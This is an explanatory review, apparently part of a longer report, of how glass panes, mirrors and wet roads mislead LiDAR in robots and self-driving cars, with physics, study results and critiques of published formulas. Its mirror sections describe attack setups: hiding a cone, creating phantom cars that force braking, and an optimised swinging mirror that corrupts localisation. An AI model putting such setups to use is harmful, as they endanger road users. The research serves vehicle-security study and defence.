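A pane of glass can also produce false points, as a mirror does. Near the perpendicular, it reflects about 8% of the pulse on the way to an object and 8% of the returning light, leaving only 0.6% after both reflections. An object that the sensor could detect directly at 200 m therefore produces a false point only if the path to it via the glass is shorter than about 15 m. At 75 degrees from the perpendicular, the limit is about 76 m. The *Ghost-FWL* dataset (2026) mainly covers false points caused by glass.

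### Why the pane itself disappears

Like a mirror, a clean pane reflects light back to the sensor only where the beam meets it almost exactly at a right angle, but that return is extremely bright. At 5 m, a matt surface of 10% reflectivity would scatter about 4 parts in 10 million of the pulse into a receiver lens 2 cm across. A perfectly flat pane at the same distance reflects nearly 8% of the pulse in a narrow beam, most of which can land on the lens, so its return is roughly 100,000 times as strong. If the beam turns about a tenth of a degree away from the perpendicular, the reflection misses the lens and the sensor receives nothing from the pane.

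Whether a pane has a right-angle point depends on its size, tilt and distance. If the pane's middle is at distance d and the pane is turned by an angle α from squarely facing the sensor, the right-angle point lies d sin α from the middle. For a pane 1.5 m wide and turned by 5 degrees, that point is on the glass only when the sensor is within 8.6 m. At 20 degrees, the sensor must be within 2.2 m. By the braking figures in the section on dark paint, a car could stop in those distances from 27 km/h and 11 km/h respectively. From 50 km/h it would need 23 m, and at that distance the pane would produce its bright return only if it were within 2 degrees of squarely facing the sensor.

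A LiDAR beam hits a vertical pane at a right angle only at the sensor's height. A sensor on a car's roof, 1.73 m above the ground, therefore gets no bright return from a glass barrier 1.1 m tall, even if the barrier faces it directly.

Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, measured how well a 280-gram drone detected glass from different angles. The drone carried an ultrasonic sensor and a time-of-flight camera, which lights the whole view at once instead of scanning it. The software looks for a small bright speck surrounded by empty space and fills that space with a surface at the speck's distance. Its recall, the share of real instances it finds, was 96% when the drone approached a pane head-on and 83% when it was 5 degrees off. With objects behind the glass, recall fell to 80% head-on and 41% at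 5 degrees, partly because the speck was no longer surrounded by empty space.

In real buildings, recall ranged from 79% in a half-glazed room to 50% on a floor with glass on all sides. Stickers on some panes prevented the speck from forming, and the ultrasonic sensor could not distinguish the glass from objects within 10 cm of it.

### Glass from its brightness pattern

*TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024), a method for small robots, searches the point cloud of an ordinary scanning LiDAR for the same bright spot. It sorts the points into three layers: below, around and above the sensor's height. In each layer, it adds up the intensities in every 5 cm square of a map. An opaque wall is bright in all three layers, but a clear pane is bright only in the middle one, so the software marks a square as glass if its middle value falls in a set range and the other two are far lower.

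This finds only a patch of the pane. The software then draws a short line through the patch, at right angles to the direction of the sensor, and treats everything beyond the line as blocked. As the robot moves, the patch and the line move along the glass.

The recorded patches are much wider than a perfectly flat pane would produce. The middle layer extends 20 cm above and below the sensor, or 11 degrees each way at a distance of 1 m. Dust, slight waviness in the glass and the receiver's response to very bright light probably all spread the spot. Without that spread, the 16-beam sensor used in the tests could easily have missed the spot, because its beams are about 2 degrees apart.

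Weerakoon and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot through five scenarios, ten times each. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or stopping permanently.

| Scenario | Successful runs with *TOPGN* | With a flat LiDAR scan only |
|---|---|---|
| Glass doors, one open and one closed, strong backlight | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Indoor glass with reflective surfaces and bright lamps | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
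| Outdoor glass in low light | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Curved acrylic | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mirrors with clear PVC and acrylic sheets | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The better of two camera-based methods succeeded in 10 of the 50 runs. It often failed because the robot froze after the software mistook free space for glass. The improvement with *TOPGN* is large, but ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

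The straight line caused some failures. At the half-open doorway, it sometimes extended across the gap, so the robot stopped in front of a passage it could have used. Sharply curved glass returned too few points for a reliable line, and a thin pane seen nearly edge-on does too. On a strongly tilted pane, the bright spot can fall outside the middle layer.

Weerakoon and colleagues also offer a proof that a path that crosses none of these lines avoids every transparent obstacle near the robot. The proof assumes that the line from the sensor to the nearest point of an obstacle meets its surface at a right angle. That is true of a large smooth wall, but the nearest point on a pane with edges is often on an edge, as with the turned pane 1.5 m wide. There may then be no bright spot.

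### Plastic, dirt and frames

Clear plastics should behave much like glass. Acrylic has a refractive index of about 1.49 and reflects 3.9% of the light at each face. Success rates were lower with acrylic and PVC in the *TOPGN* tests, but the plastic obstacles also had more difficult shapes and stood among mirrors, so the results don't show that plastic is harder to detect. Weerakoon and colleagues do report that more transparent and more strongly curved obstacles return lower average intensities.

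None of these studies tested loose clear plastic film, whose creases might reflect light at several angles. Kobayashi and colleagues laid window film on a road, but that film blocks infrared light, so it is not transparent at the laser's wavelength.

Dirt makes glass easier to detect because it scatters light in many directions. If matt dust with a reflectivity of 20% covers 3% of a pane, the pane has an effective reflectivity of 0.6%, slightly more than the 0.53% that the sensor in the dark-paint example needs at 23 m. In one of Weerakoon and colleagues' scenes, dust made the glass show up as an ordinary obstacle, so their method wasn't needed to detect it. But a wall of 50% reflectivity 10 m behind the dusty pane would return about 30 times as much light, and a sensor that reports only the strongest return would record only the wall.

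*Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a study of indoor drones, notes that glass often has visible edges and frames that produce reliable measurements. At driving distances, however, frames are small targets. A post 5 cm wide and 23 m away covers an angle of 0.12 degrees, so a sensor that fires every 0.2 degrees puts at most one column of points on it. Even if the sensor detects both posts of a frame, software that does not recognise the frame can treat the space between them as passable.

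### Glass from its surroundings

Tibebu and colleagues looked for the edges of a glass pane using only LiDAR data. Their software takes eleven neighbouring distance measurements at a time and flags groups that vary more than usual. It then looks for an edge where distance jumps up and intensity drops, followed by one where distance drops and intensity jumps up, and fills in a straight surface between them. The three tests used single- and double-glazed walls 2 to 4 m from the sensor.

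The method found 96.2% of the points that had passed through glass, and its accuracy on all other points appears to have been 92 to 96%. If so, about half of the points it labelled as glass were something else, because the other points outnumbered the glass points sixteen to one. Tibebu and colleagues say that the method mislabelled some wall next to the panes and that this did not harm the map. A few false points beside an opening could matter more on a road.

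*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, uses a camera to find the glass and LiDAR to locate it. A slimmed-down version of SAM 3, a general image model that outlines objects named in a text prompt, outlines each pane in the camera image. The software then collects the LiDAR points in and around that outline and searches them for upright posts and horizontal bars, which give it candidate positions for the pane.

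A candidate can be badly wrong if one of its posts belongs to something behind the glass. The software therefore checks each candidate's direction against the image, without needing to know the distance. Any two pixels on the top edge of the pane define a plane through the camera, and the real edge must lie somewhere in that plane. If n is the perpendicular to the plane and g is the direction of gravity, a horizontal edge must run along

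d = (n × g) / |n × g|

The software rejects a candidate pane that disagrees too much with this direction. A pane 4 m long can differ from it by up to 11 degrees and a short one by up to 30, because the same angle moves the end of a longer pane further. The software can also remove a pane based on later views, for example if the pane crosses open floor or drifts away from the glass in the image as the robot moves.

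Guo and colleagues tested *GlassGuard* on recordings from a wheeled robot in nine indoor and outdoor scenes around buildings, by day and night. The scenes included glass doors, office partitions, frosted panels, balustrades and tinted windows. On a map with 1 m cells, the method eventually marked 85% of the glass with a panoramic camera and 82% with an ordinary one, while two other methods marked 61% and 44%. *GlassGuard*'s map contained 15 to 17 falsely occupied cells at a time, compared with 290 and 85 for the other two methods.

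On coverage alone, the rival with 290 false cells would have ranked above *GlassGuard*. Within 2 m of the robot, it had 98% of the glass on its current map, compared with 89% for *GlassGuard*, but it had also marked much of the free space as blocked. In a separate test on four scenes, switching off the direction check raised the number of false cells by 75% but changed eventual coverage by less than one percentage point.

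Glass must appear on the map early enough for a car to stop. The next table shows Guo and colleagues' results alongside the highest speed from which the car in the earlier example could stop in time.

| Distance left to the glass | Glass mapped by then, panoramic camera | Glass mapped by then, ordinary camera | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 48% | 33% | 30 km/h |
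| 8 m | 58% | 54% | 26 km/h |
| 5 m | 71% | 69% | 19 km/h |

Guo and colleagues designed the method for robots, and in most scenes it located panes only within 10 m. It took about 0.74 seconds per image on a laptop, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 10 m. The method assumes that panes are flat and nearly vertical, and Guo and colleagues leave curved and strongly tilted glass to future work. Frameless glass is also likely to be difficult if no nearby structure provides a line for the software to use. In the published examples, the planned routes go around the glass, but Guo and colleagues did not count collisions.

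### Evidence from the road

Almost all of this evidence comes from buildings. Tibebu and colleagues used a vehicle testbed, but their three experiments took place in rooms. Four of the five *TOPGN* scenarios were indoors, as were the drone tests. *GlassGuard* has the most outdoor data, but its robot averaged about 2 km/h over 2.1 km. There appears to be no published controlled test of a self-driving car approaching a transparent obstacle on a road, and no documented crash in which such a car hit glass that its LiDAR had missed.

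The windows of other vehicles are the transparent surfaces that road vehicles encounter most often. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), a study of simulated training data, notes that LiDAR usually penetrates glass at least partly, and its simulator needed new vehicle models to let beams pass through car windows. Windows rarely hide a whole car from LiDAR, because the metal around them still returns light. A bus shelter or a clear noise barrier has much less opaque material to return it.

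The closest incidents involved delivery robots on pavements. On 22 and 24 March 2026, robots from two companies broke through the glass of bus shelters in Chicago, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab. Nobody was hurt. The head of Serve Robotics, which ran the first robot, said three internal sensors had failed at the same time and the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. Videos described by Popular Science show the robot driving almost halfway past the shelter before turning into the pane.

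Coco Robotics, which ran the second robot, blamed muted daylight and a remote operator who chose to steer around a shelter post and through the shelter. The operator apparently mistook the space between the posts for an opening. Coco's robots carry laser sensors as well as cameras. LiDAR supplies its own light, so muted daylight does not explain why it would miss a pane of glass. Neither company has published the sensor data, so what LiDAR recorded in the crashes is not publicly known.

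Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering and a co-author of the drone study, suggested that dirt and snow make shelters easier to detect in winter and that rain can make the glass transparent again. If so, a robot could pass a shelter safely for months and then fail to detect it after a storm. Serve told CBS News that its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident, but that total does not measure how often they had approached clean glass. The company has since made its robots slow down near bus shelters, which requires knowing where the shelters are.

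## Mirrors that hide objects or create phantoms

A mirror hides whatever is behind it, as an absorbing cloth does, but the sensor often still receives a return from that direction. If the mirror deflects the beam to a car, the point cloud shows a nonexistent car behind the mirror. If it deflects the beam to bare road, the point cloud can show clear road where there is an obstacle.

### Where the phantom appears

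If the sensor is at the origin and its beam reflects off a mirror at x and then hits an object at q, the sensor places the point at a distance of |x| + |q − x| in the direction it fired the pulse.

This is the position of the object's mirror image. Reflecting q across the mirror plane gives a point q′ that is as far from x as q is. Because the beam leaves the mirror at the same angle at which it arrived, q′ also lies on the straight continuation of the beam. If m is any point on the mirror and n is the unit vector perpendicular to its surface,

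q′ = q − 2[(q − m) · n] n

The term in square brackets is the object's distance from the mirror plane, so the formula moves the object straight through the plane to the same distance on the other side.

In a two-dimensional example with coordinates in metres, the sensor is at (0, 0), the mirror passes through (10, 0) with n = (−1, 1)/√2, and the object is at (10, 6). Then q − m is (0, 6), and the object is 6/√2 = 4.24 m from the mirror plane. Subtracting 2 × 4.24 × n, which is (−6, 6), from the object's position puts the phantom at (16, 0). The folded path gives the same result, since the 10 m from the sensor to the mirror and the 6 m from the mirror to the object add up to 16 m, which the sensor places straight ahead.

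A mirror loses far less light than a pane of glass. If it reflects 90% of the laser light, 81% is left after the reflections on the way out and back. An object that the sensor could detect directly at up to 200 m can then produce a phantom over a folded path of up to 180 m, compared with about 15 m for glass that the beam strikes nearly perpendicularly.

The mirror's size limits how much of the phantom the sensor can see at once, because every beam that produces the phantom has to hit the mirror. In the example, the mirror is 0.6 m wide but stands at 45 degrees, so it appears only 0.42 m wide from the sensor. The beams that hit it span about 0.7 m at the phantom's distance, so the sensor sees only a strip of the reflected car. The strip shifts as the vehicle moves.

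A phantom always lies behind the mirror, on a line from the sensor through the mirror. A roadside mirror on a straight road can therefore produce phantoms only off the road. In a turn, the car's planned path can cross the area behind the mirror, where a phantom can block it. Simulated drives by Bouferroum and colleagues are consistent with this geometry. On a straight route, every phantom that Autoware's tracker reported was at least 5.9 m to the side of the car's path.

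The image of a parked car stays still as long as the mirror does. If the mirror reflects the approaching vehicle itself, the phantom moves too. A car that drives at 8 km/h straight toward a mirror facing it produces a phantom that approaches it at 16 km/h.

### Hiding a traffic cone

Yahia and colleagues tested both effects with the 128-beam sensor mounted 2.2 m above the ground. For the hiding trials, they placed a 50 cm tall traffic cone 4 m in front of the stationary car. Between the two they put a 60 by 40 cm mirror, either facing the car or angled at 15, 30 or 45 degrees. They ran each arrangement twice for 10 seconds, recording about 100 scans per run. The cone produced a compact cluster of points when there was no mirror, but no points at any of the four angles when the mirror was in place.

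The study also fed such scenes to Autoware. Its occupancy grid marked the cone's position as occupied when there was no mirror, but as free when the mirror was in place, although both the cone and the mirror stood there.

The road looked clear because, by the image formula, an upright mirror changes an object's horizontal position but not its height. The image of a flat road is then a flat road at the same height. For example, a beam that hits the mirror 4 m from the sensor and half a metre above the ground bounces down to the road 1.2 m in front of the mirror. The sensor records a point at road height 1.2 m behind the mirror, which is where the beam would have reached the road without the mirror and the cone. Autoware's ground-removal step therefore accepted the points as continuous road.

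This holds whichever way an upright mirror is turned, as long as the beam lands on flat road, so testing four angles shows less about robustness than it seems to. If the mirror leans by 5 degrees, however, the reflected road slopes by 10 degrees, and its points rise above the real road or sink below it. A mirror sheet lying flat on the road, like the one Kobayashi and colleagues tested, leaves a gap in the scan instead of false road.

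The missing cone points alone prove little, because any opaque panel would hide a cone behind it. The mirror's failure to register as an obstacle in the cone's place matters more. Yahia and colleagues compared the mirror only with the cone in plain view; a plain board of the same size would have been a useful control. They also show the free space in example grids without counting how many scans produced it.

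Other mirrors in the same study were visible. Bouferroum and colleagues analysed the recordings of the phantom trials and found that the mirror boards returned 4.4 to 13.4 times as much light as other surfaces at similar distances. The white board to which those mirrors were fixed may account for some of the brightness.

The mirror is also a solid object in front of the cone. To hide a cone that tall from a sensor 2.2 m up, the mirror had to stand almost against it, so a car that drove on would hit the mirror first. The danger is real, but in this trial the software missed two obstacles, the mirror and the cone behind it, rather than a single hazard in an otherwise empty lane.

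Yahia and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a roadside mirror hides roadworks in the lane ahead. This cannot work on a straight road, because the line from the sensor to an object in its own lane never leaves the lane. On a bend, a roadside mirror could block the view until the car is far enough around the curve. The study didn't test whether a mirror could hide an object from a moving car under automatic control.

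### A phantom at a turn

For the phantom trials, Yahia and colleagues fixed square mirror tiles, each 30 cm wide, to a board at the edge of a junction. They tested two, four and six tiles, each at 30, 45 and 60 degrees to the sensor's forward axis, for a total of nine arrangements. A driver approached from about 20 m away at 8 km/h and made the turn while the sensor recorded. Points appeared behind the mirror in all nine arrangements.

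The study describes the reflected object in one place as a roadside structure and in another as the side of the test car. Bouferroum and colleagues later labelled parts of the nine recordings by hand, point by point, and identified the phantom as the car's own image. The two studies share three authors, so this is not an independent check, but it is a more detailed one. Dividing their totals by the number of scans gives the average number of phantom points per scan:

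| Mirror angle | Two tiles | Four tiles | Six tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 105 | 216 | 250 |
| 45° | 28 | 77 | 104 |
| 60° | 8 | 31 | 37 |

Doubling the mirror area from two tiles to four multiplied the number of points by two to four. Going from four tiles to six increased the area by 50% but the number of points by only 15 to 35%. One likely reason is that enlarging the mirror stops adding points once it shows most of the reflected object. Each arrangement was recorded only once, so small differences in the car's path could also have affected the counts.

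Autoware also detected the phantom with more confidence as the mirror area increased. With two tiles, the occupancy grid contained a thin line of occupied cells and the detector reported an "unknown" object with low confidence. With four, the grid contained a dense cluster and the detector reported a car with 65% confidence. With six, the occupied area was about the size of a car and the confidence was 74%.

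Those confidence values come from selected moments. Bouferroum and colleagues also ran the same type of detector, a neural network called CenterPoint, on all 216 labelled scans that contained a phantom. With a minimum confidence score of 0.35, it reported a car in 13 of them (6%). A planner that reacted only to detected cars would have ignored the phantom in most of these scans.

Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the car's path, whatever its class. In the recordings with the largest mirror, simple clustering produced an obstacle that overlapped that path or the small safety margin around it in 41 of 85 scans, a much larger share than with the detector.

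In the final trials, Yahia and colleagues let Autoware drive with all six tiles in place and a safety driver on board. At 30 degrees, the phantom appeared suddenly when the car was nearly through the tightest part of the turn, and the car braked hard. At 45 degrees, the car stopped early in the turn. At 60 degrees, it stopped before the turn for an object that the detector labelled "unknown".

These trials show that an ordinary mirror can make a real self-driving car stop when nothing is in its way, but not how reliably. The study says the car stopped in "every successful attack" but doesn't give the number of attempts. It also calls the braking at 30 degrees extremely abrupt but gives no deceleration figures. At 8 km/h, the car in the earlier braking example would stop within 1.5 m.

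All the physical trials used one type of sensor at one campus site, in clear, dry weather. Their low speed is fairly realistic, because a roadside mirror can block a car's path only in a turn, and cars take turns slowly. Yahia and colleagues give 10 to 20 km/h as typical for approaching a junction. Speed still affects how long a phantom lasts. The labelled phantoms lasted an average of 2.4 seconds per recording, but a car at 20 km/h would cover the same stretch in about one second.

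A short halt can be dangerous if another vehicle is following. In Bouferroum and colleagues' simulated turn at 45 degrees, the median halt lasted 0.88 seconds because the visible part of the phantom shrank as the car approached, and the software then dropped it. Such halts led to the rear-end collisions mentioned earlier, in which the following car had a simulated reaction time of 1.75 seconds.

### Formulas that contradict the geometry

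Yahia and colleagues also fitted formulas to their recordings to predict where a phantom appears and how many points it has. Their formula for the phantom's sideways offset X, in metres, is

X = 0.98 d tan(2θ) − 0.05

where d is the distance from the sensor to the mirror and θ is the mirror's angle. At 45 degrees, one of the three angles they tested, 2θ is 90 degrees and the tangent is undefined. In the worked example, the mirror also stands at 45 degrees, and the phantom's sideways offset is simply zero.

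The formula fails because it uses the beam's path after reflection to locate the phantom. A mirror at angle θ turns the beam by 2θ, which determines where the real object must be to produce a phantom. The sensor places the phantom along the direction in which it fired the pulse, so the sideways offset depends on the direction from the sensor to the mirror and the length of the folded path.

The formula also does not match the study's own description. Yahia and colleagues write that the offset grows dramatically from 30 to 60 degrees and that the tangent predicts this precisely. But the tangents for those two angles, tan 60° and tan 120°, are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the formula predicts offsets of almost equal size on opposite sides.

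The study nevertheless reports a perfect fit (R² = 1.00) for one recording at 45 degrees. The printed formula cannot have produced that curve, because it is undefined at that angle. Perhaps the team fitted a separate straight line to each recording. If the mirror stays in roughly the same direction, the offset grows roughly in proportion to distance, so a straight line would fit well.

The formula for the phantom's total distance R has a different problem:

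R = 1.02 d^0.88 (1 + 0.15θ + 0.08θ²)

For a mirror 4 m away at 30 degrees, with θ in radians, R is 3.8 m. This would put the phantom in front of the mirror, which is impossible because the folded path includes the whole distance to the mirror. The first formula gives a sideways offset of 6.7 m for the same mirror, but an object 3.8 m away cannot be 6.7 m to one side.

Yahia and colleagues attribute the exponent of 0.88 to the laser beam widening and partly spilling over the mirror's edges. But at a few metres the beam is only about a centimetre wide, so only beams at the very edge of a 30 cm tile could spill over. The folded path suggests a simpler explanation. If the reflected object is a fixed distance s from the mirror, then R = d + s, and fitting a power law to that sum gives an exponent below 1. This can explain only part of the data, because s is not fixed for the car's own image.

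The third formula predicts the number of phantom points. It multiplies the mirror's area to the power 1.25 by a power of cos θ and a bell-shaped function of distance. Doubling the area therefore multiplies the number of points by about 2.4, so the effect of area is super-linear. The study's main text mistakenly calls it "sub-linear", although the appendix correctly describes an exponent above 1 as super-linear.

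The point counts are also inconsistent with each other. In the appendix, the peak at 30 degrees rises from 25 points with two tiles to over 400 with six, a sixteenfold increase. The formula predicts an increase of only 4 to 4.5 times, depending on the area used for six tiles. The study gives that area as 0.6 m², but six 30 cm square tiles cover 0.54 m². The peak of 25 points for two tiles at 30 degrees also conflicts with the study's simulation results, which list about 200 points, and with the later hand labels, which average 105.

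According to a fourth formula, the phantom is visible over a range of distances 2.2 to 3.0 m long. The length of this range depends on the mirror's area but not on the angle. The text, however, describes the phantom as brief at 30 degrees and persistent at 60.

These errors weaken the evidence from the study's simulated crashes in the CARLA driving simulator, where the formulas determined when and where a phantom appeared. They don't affect the recordings or the car's behaviour in the physical trials. The errors are in the 2025 version of the study, and a later version appeared at a USENIX vehicle-security symposium in 2026.

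### A moving mirror and the vehicle's position

Mirrors can also disturb a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) studied LiDAR SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which software works out a vehicle's movement by matching each scan to earlier ones while it builds a map. Mirrors add points that move, which cause the same registration problem that missing landmarks caused in the section on absorbing cloth.

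A fixed mirror's image of a fixed wall is also fixed, so its points shift between scans just as real points do when the vehicle moves. These points put false structures on the map, but they mostly imply the same vehicle movement as the real points.

If the mirror turns by a small angle δ, each phantom point swings by 2δ around the mirror's axis. A point at distance r from the axis moves by

L = 2r sin δ

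In the worked example, r is 6 m, so turning the mirror by 1 degree moves the phantom by 21 cm. The matching software treats the surroundings as still, so it counts part of this movement as the vehicle's own.

The more weight phantom points carry when the software matches two scans, the more they distort its estimate of the vehicle's motion. In the simplest case, where the software estimates only a shift, the least-squares estimate is the weighted average of the shifts of all matched points. If phantom points carry 10% of the weight and move 20 cm between two scans, the estimate is off by 2 cm. At ten scans per second, repeating this error with every scan adds up to 20 cm in one second. Matching software usually discards pairs of points that are too far apart, so a phantom that jumps a long way between scans has little effect.

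Some of this error should cancel when the mirror swings back. A heading error has a more lasting effect because the software adds every later movement in the wrong direction. In Nagata and colleagues' simulations, the largest heading errors averaged 6.5 to 9.7 degrees, depending on the software. A 9.7-degree error, if it persisted, would add 1.7 m of sideways drift for every 10 m travelled.

Nagata and colleagues tested three SLAM programs. KISS-ICP uses only LiDAR, while FAST-LIO2 and GLIM also use a motion sensor. They simulated a route without a mirror, with a swinging mirror at random positions, and with the mirror at a position chosen by an optimisation program. They ran each condition 20 times, then did an outdoor test. The table gives the typical distance between the estimated and reference paths (the root-mean-square error).

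| SLAM program | Simulation, no mirror | Simulation, random position | Simulation, optimised position | Outdoor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 m | 0.43 m | 3.31 m | 6.03 m |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 m | 0.43 m | 2.29 m | 3.46 m |
| GLIM | 0.21 m | 0.55 m | 2.90 m | 4.77 m |

On average, the optimised mirror position increased the error 6.1 times compared with random positions. The effect weakened when the mirror was farther from the route, and beyond 3 m optimising the position lost most of its advantage.

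Nagata and colleagues simulated the blocked view and the phantom points separately to find out which caused the error. Blocking alone gave errors of 0.13 to 0.24 m, close to those without a mirror, while phantom points alone gave errors of 2.24 to 3.26 m, nearly as large as with both effects together. The study does not compare the swinging mirror with a stationary one at the optimised position, so it does not measure how much of the error the swinging causes.

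The simulator reproduces the geometry of a real mirror fairly well. Nagata and colleagues recorded a scene with a mirror, then recorded it again without the mirror and simulated the mirror's effect on the second recording. They report a difference of 0.028 m between the two point clouds. However, they define this difference as the sum of two average squared distances, so its unit should be square metres. This makes the typical mismatch about 12 cm, which is still small compared with errors of several metres.

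For the outdoor test, they mounted an automotive LiDAR on an electric wheelchair and drove it past a full-length household mirror. The sensor marks its own pulses to guard against laser spoofing, but this did not protect it against a passive mirror. In an indoor check, a moving mirror also produced phantom points on three other LiDAR models. This evidence covers more sensors than that of Yahia and colleagues, but it covers only the phantom points, not their effect on localisation.

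Wind made the motorised mirror unreliable outdoors, so someone swung it by hand. This suggests the movement does not need to be very precise, but swinging the mirror by hand also makes the test hard to repeat. The study reports only one error value per program, with no spread across repeated runs. The reference path came from satellite positioning during a separate drive without the mirror, and two drives along the same course can differ, though probably not by several metres.

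Even the smallest outdoor error, 3.46 m, is about twelve times the 0.29 m that Nagata and colleagues use as the threshold for leaving an urban lane. But the wheelchair didn't steer by the estimated position, so the test showed only that the estimate was wrong, not that a vehicle would leave its path. None of the three programs used satellite positioning or wheel sensors, which many road vehicles carry and which Nagata and colleagues recommend as a defence. The sensor also covered only 120 degrees, so phantom points probably made up a larger share of each scan than they would with a 360-degree sensor.

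## Wet roads and puddles

Still water on a road acts like a weak mirror. It reflects only 2% of the light that hits it from directly above, but far more of a LiDAR beam, which reaches the road ahead at a shallow angle. Dry asphalt scatters some of the beam back to the sensor, but a film of water reflects part of it away from the vehicle and weakens the part that comes back.

### What a film of water does to the beam

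A beam that arrives at an angle θ from the perpendicular bends as it enters the water. Snell's law gives its new angle φ:

sin φ = sin θ / n

Here n is the refractive index, about 1.33 for water. The share of light that reflects depends on its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. The Fresnel equations give one value for light that oscillates horizontally (R₁) and another for light that oscillates in the vertical plane of the beam (R₂):

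R₁ = ((cos θ − n cos φ) / (cos θ + n cos φ))²

R₂ = ((n cos θ − cos φ) / (n cos θ + cos φ))²

For unpolarised light, the reflected share R is the average of R₁ and R₂. If a sensor 1.8 m above the road aims at a point 20 m away, θ is 84.9 degrees and φ is 48.5 degrees. R₁ is then 66%, R₂ is 48% and R is 57%.

The rest of the light enters the water and reaches the asphalt, which absorbs most of it and scatters the remainder. Scattered light that meets the surface more than 49 degrees from the perpendicular reflects back down to the asphalt. Light that does leave the water spreads over a wider range of angles, which dims it by a factor of n². Because the light crosses the surface twice, a road under a smooth film returns roughly (1 − R)²/n² as much light as when dry.

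| Distance along the road | Angle from the perpendicular | Reflected by the water | Road's return, compared with dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 70° | 13.5% | 42% |
| 10 m | 80° | 34% | 25% |
| 20 m | 85° | 57% | 10% |
| 40 m | 87° | 76% | 3% |

The example sensor from the section on dark paint, mounted at this height, detects a dry road of 10% reflectivity out to about 26 m. With a smooth film of water on the road, it would detect the surface only out to about 14 m.

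The depth of the water film matters mainly because asphalt is rough. A thin film leaves the tips of the stones exposed, and they scatter light much as they do when dry. Once water covers the tips, more depth hardly changes the reflection at the surface.

Deeper water also absorbs more light, and the amount varies greatly with wavelength. At a range of 20 m, the beam travels about 3 mm in and out through a film 1 mm deep. The film absorbs about 2% of the light at 905 nm but more than 95% at 1550 nm. Other things being equal, a 1550 nm sensor therefore stops detecting the wet road sooner. The mirror reflection is almost the same at both wavelengths because it happens at the surface.

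Even at 905 nm, clear water 30 cm deep absorbs all but about 0.2% of the light that enters it at this angle. At a distance, a LiDAR sensor may therefore record nothing from either a harmless film or a flood deep enough to float a car. The vehicle would have to judge the depth another way, such as by comparing the edge of the water with the road heights on a stored map. Muddy water may scatter some light back from near its surface, which would help locate the water but wouldn't show its depth.

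Ripples don't restore the road's return, because a patch of water 20 m away would have to tilt by 85 degrees to reflect a beam straight back. Gentle ripples do break up reflected images. A slope of 5 degrees turns the reflected beam by 10 degrees, which moves it about 0.9 m up or down at a car 5 m beyond the puddle, so some beams miss the part of the car they would otherwise have hit.

### Missing road, mirrored vehicles and a tilted ground

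LiDAR software can detect a black box by the gap it leaves in the returns from the road behind it. If the road is wet, the returns at that distance may already be missing, so the software can miss the box. It can also mistake a wet patch for the gap behind a hidden object.

Light that bounces off the water can produce phantoms. Suppose the beam hits a puddle 20 m away. It leaves the water at the same shallow angle and rises 9 cm for every metre it travels, so it hits the back of a car 5 m beyond the puddle, 45 cm above the road. If the light returns the same way, the sensor places the point 45 cm below the road. The mirror-image formula in the previous section shows that flat water reverses an object's height and leaves its horizontal position unchanged, so the phantom is an upside-down car directly beneath the real one.

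Two reflections of 57% each leave this return about a third as strong as a direct one over the same distance. If the puddle were 5 m away, the return would be only about 2% as strong as a direct one.

A phantom directly beneath a real car is unlikely to cause unnecessary braking, because the real car already occupies that part of the map, but it could stretch the car's bounding box downwards. If an object such as an overhead sign hangs 6 m above an empty lane, however, its phantom lies 6 m below the lane, and an occupancy grid that ignores height would mark an obstacle there. Software can prevent this by discarding points well below the road, provided it can locate the road surface.

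The software's estimate of the ground plane can be wrong on a wet road. With few distant road points, the software fits the plane mostly to points near the vehicle, and false points below the road can pull the plane down. A tilt of 1 degree puts the plane 35 cm too low or too high at a distance of 20 m. The road can look like an obstacle if the plane is too low, and the ground-removal step can delete a low object along with the road if the plane is too high.

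Several studies have counted missing road points, and one has tested how the gaps affect defences against spoofing. The mirrored car and the tilted ground plane follow from the geometry, but the wet-road studies discussed below report only point counts and detection scores, not the number of points below the road or the error in the ground plane.

### A model of wet ground

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, developed a way to turn a dry scan into an artificial wet one. They had found that wet roads were the main cause of lost road points in a large set of bad-weather recordings. Their model works in five steps:

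1. It fits a plane to the road and treats every point within 0.5 m of that plane as ground.
2. For each ground point, it works out the beam's angle α from the perpendicular and recovers the dry reflectivity, ρ₀ = i / (P cos α). Here i is the recorded intensity and P is the laser's strength at that distance, which the model estimates from the scan itself.
3. It uses Snell's law and the Fresnel equations to calculate the share of light that enters the water (Tₐ), the share that leaves it (T_w) and the share that the surface reflects back down to the road (R_w). Adding up the repeated bounces gives T = Tₐ ρ₀ T_w / (1 − ρ₀ R_w).
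4. It mixes dry and wet reflection according to how far the water fills the road's texture. If the water is d_w deep and the texture is d_p deep, the wet share is γ = d_w/d_p, up to a maximum of 1. The new reflectivity is ρ_w = (1 − γ) ρ₀ + γ T / cos α.
5. It calculates the new intensity, P ρ_w cos α, and deletes the point if this is below the sensor's noise level.

The team set the texture depth at 1.2 mm, so a 0.53 mm film of water makes the road 44% wet. They chose 0.53 mm because they had a real motorway scan at that depth, which they show beside a dry scan and a simulated wet one. They compare the scans visually and at a single water depth.

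The printed formulas mishandle the angle. Step 4 divides the wet part by cos α and step 5 multiplies by it again, so the cosine cancels for the wet part but not for the dry one. For a full film 20 m from a sensor 1.8 m high, this would make the road about three times as bright as it was when dry. The real wet scan has missing road points, so the software that produced the results presumably handles the angle differently.

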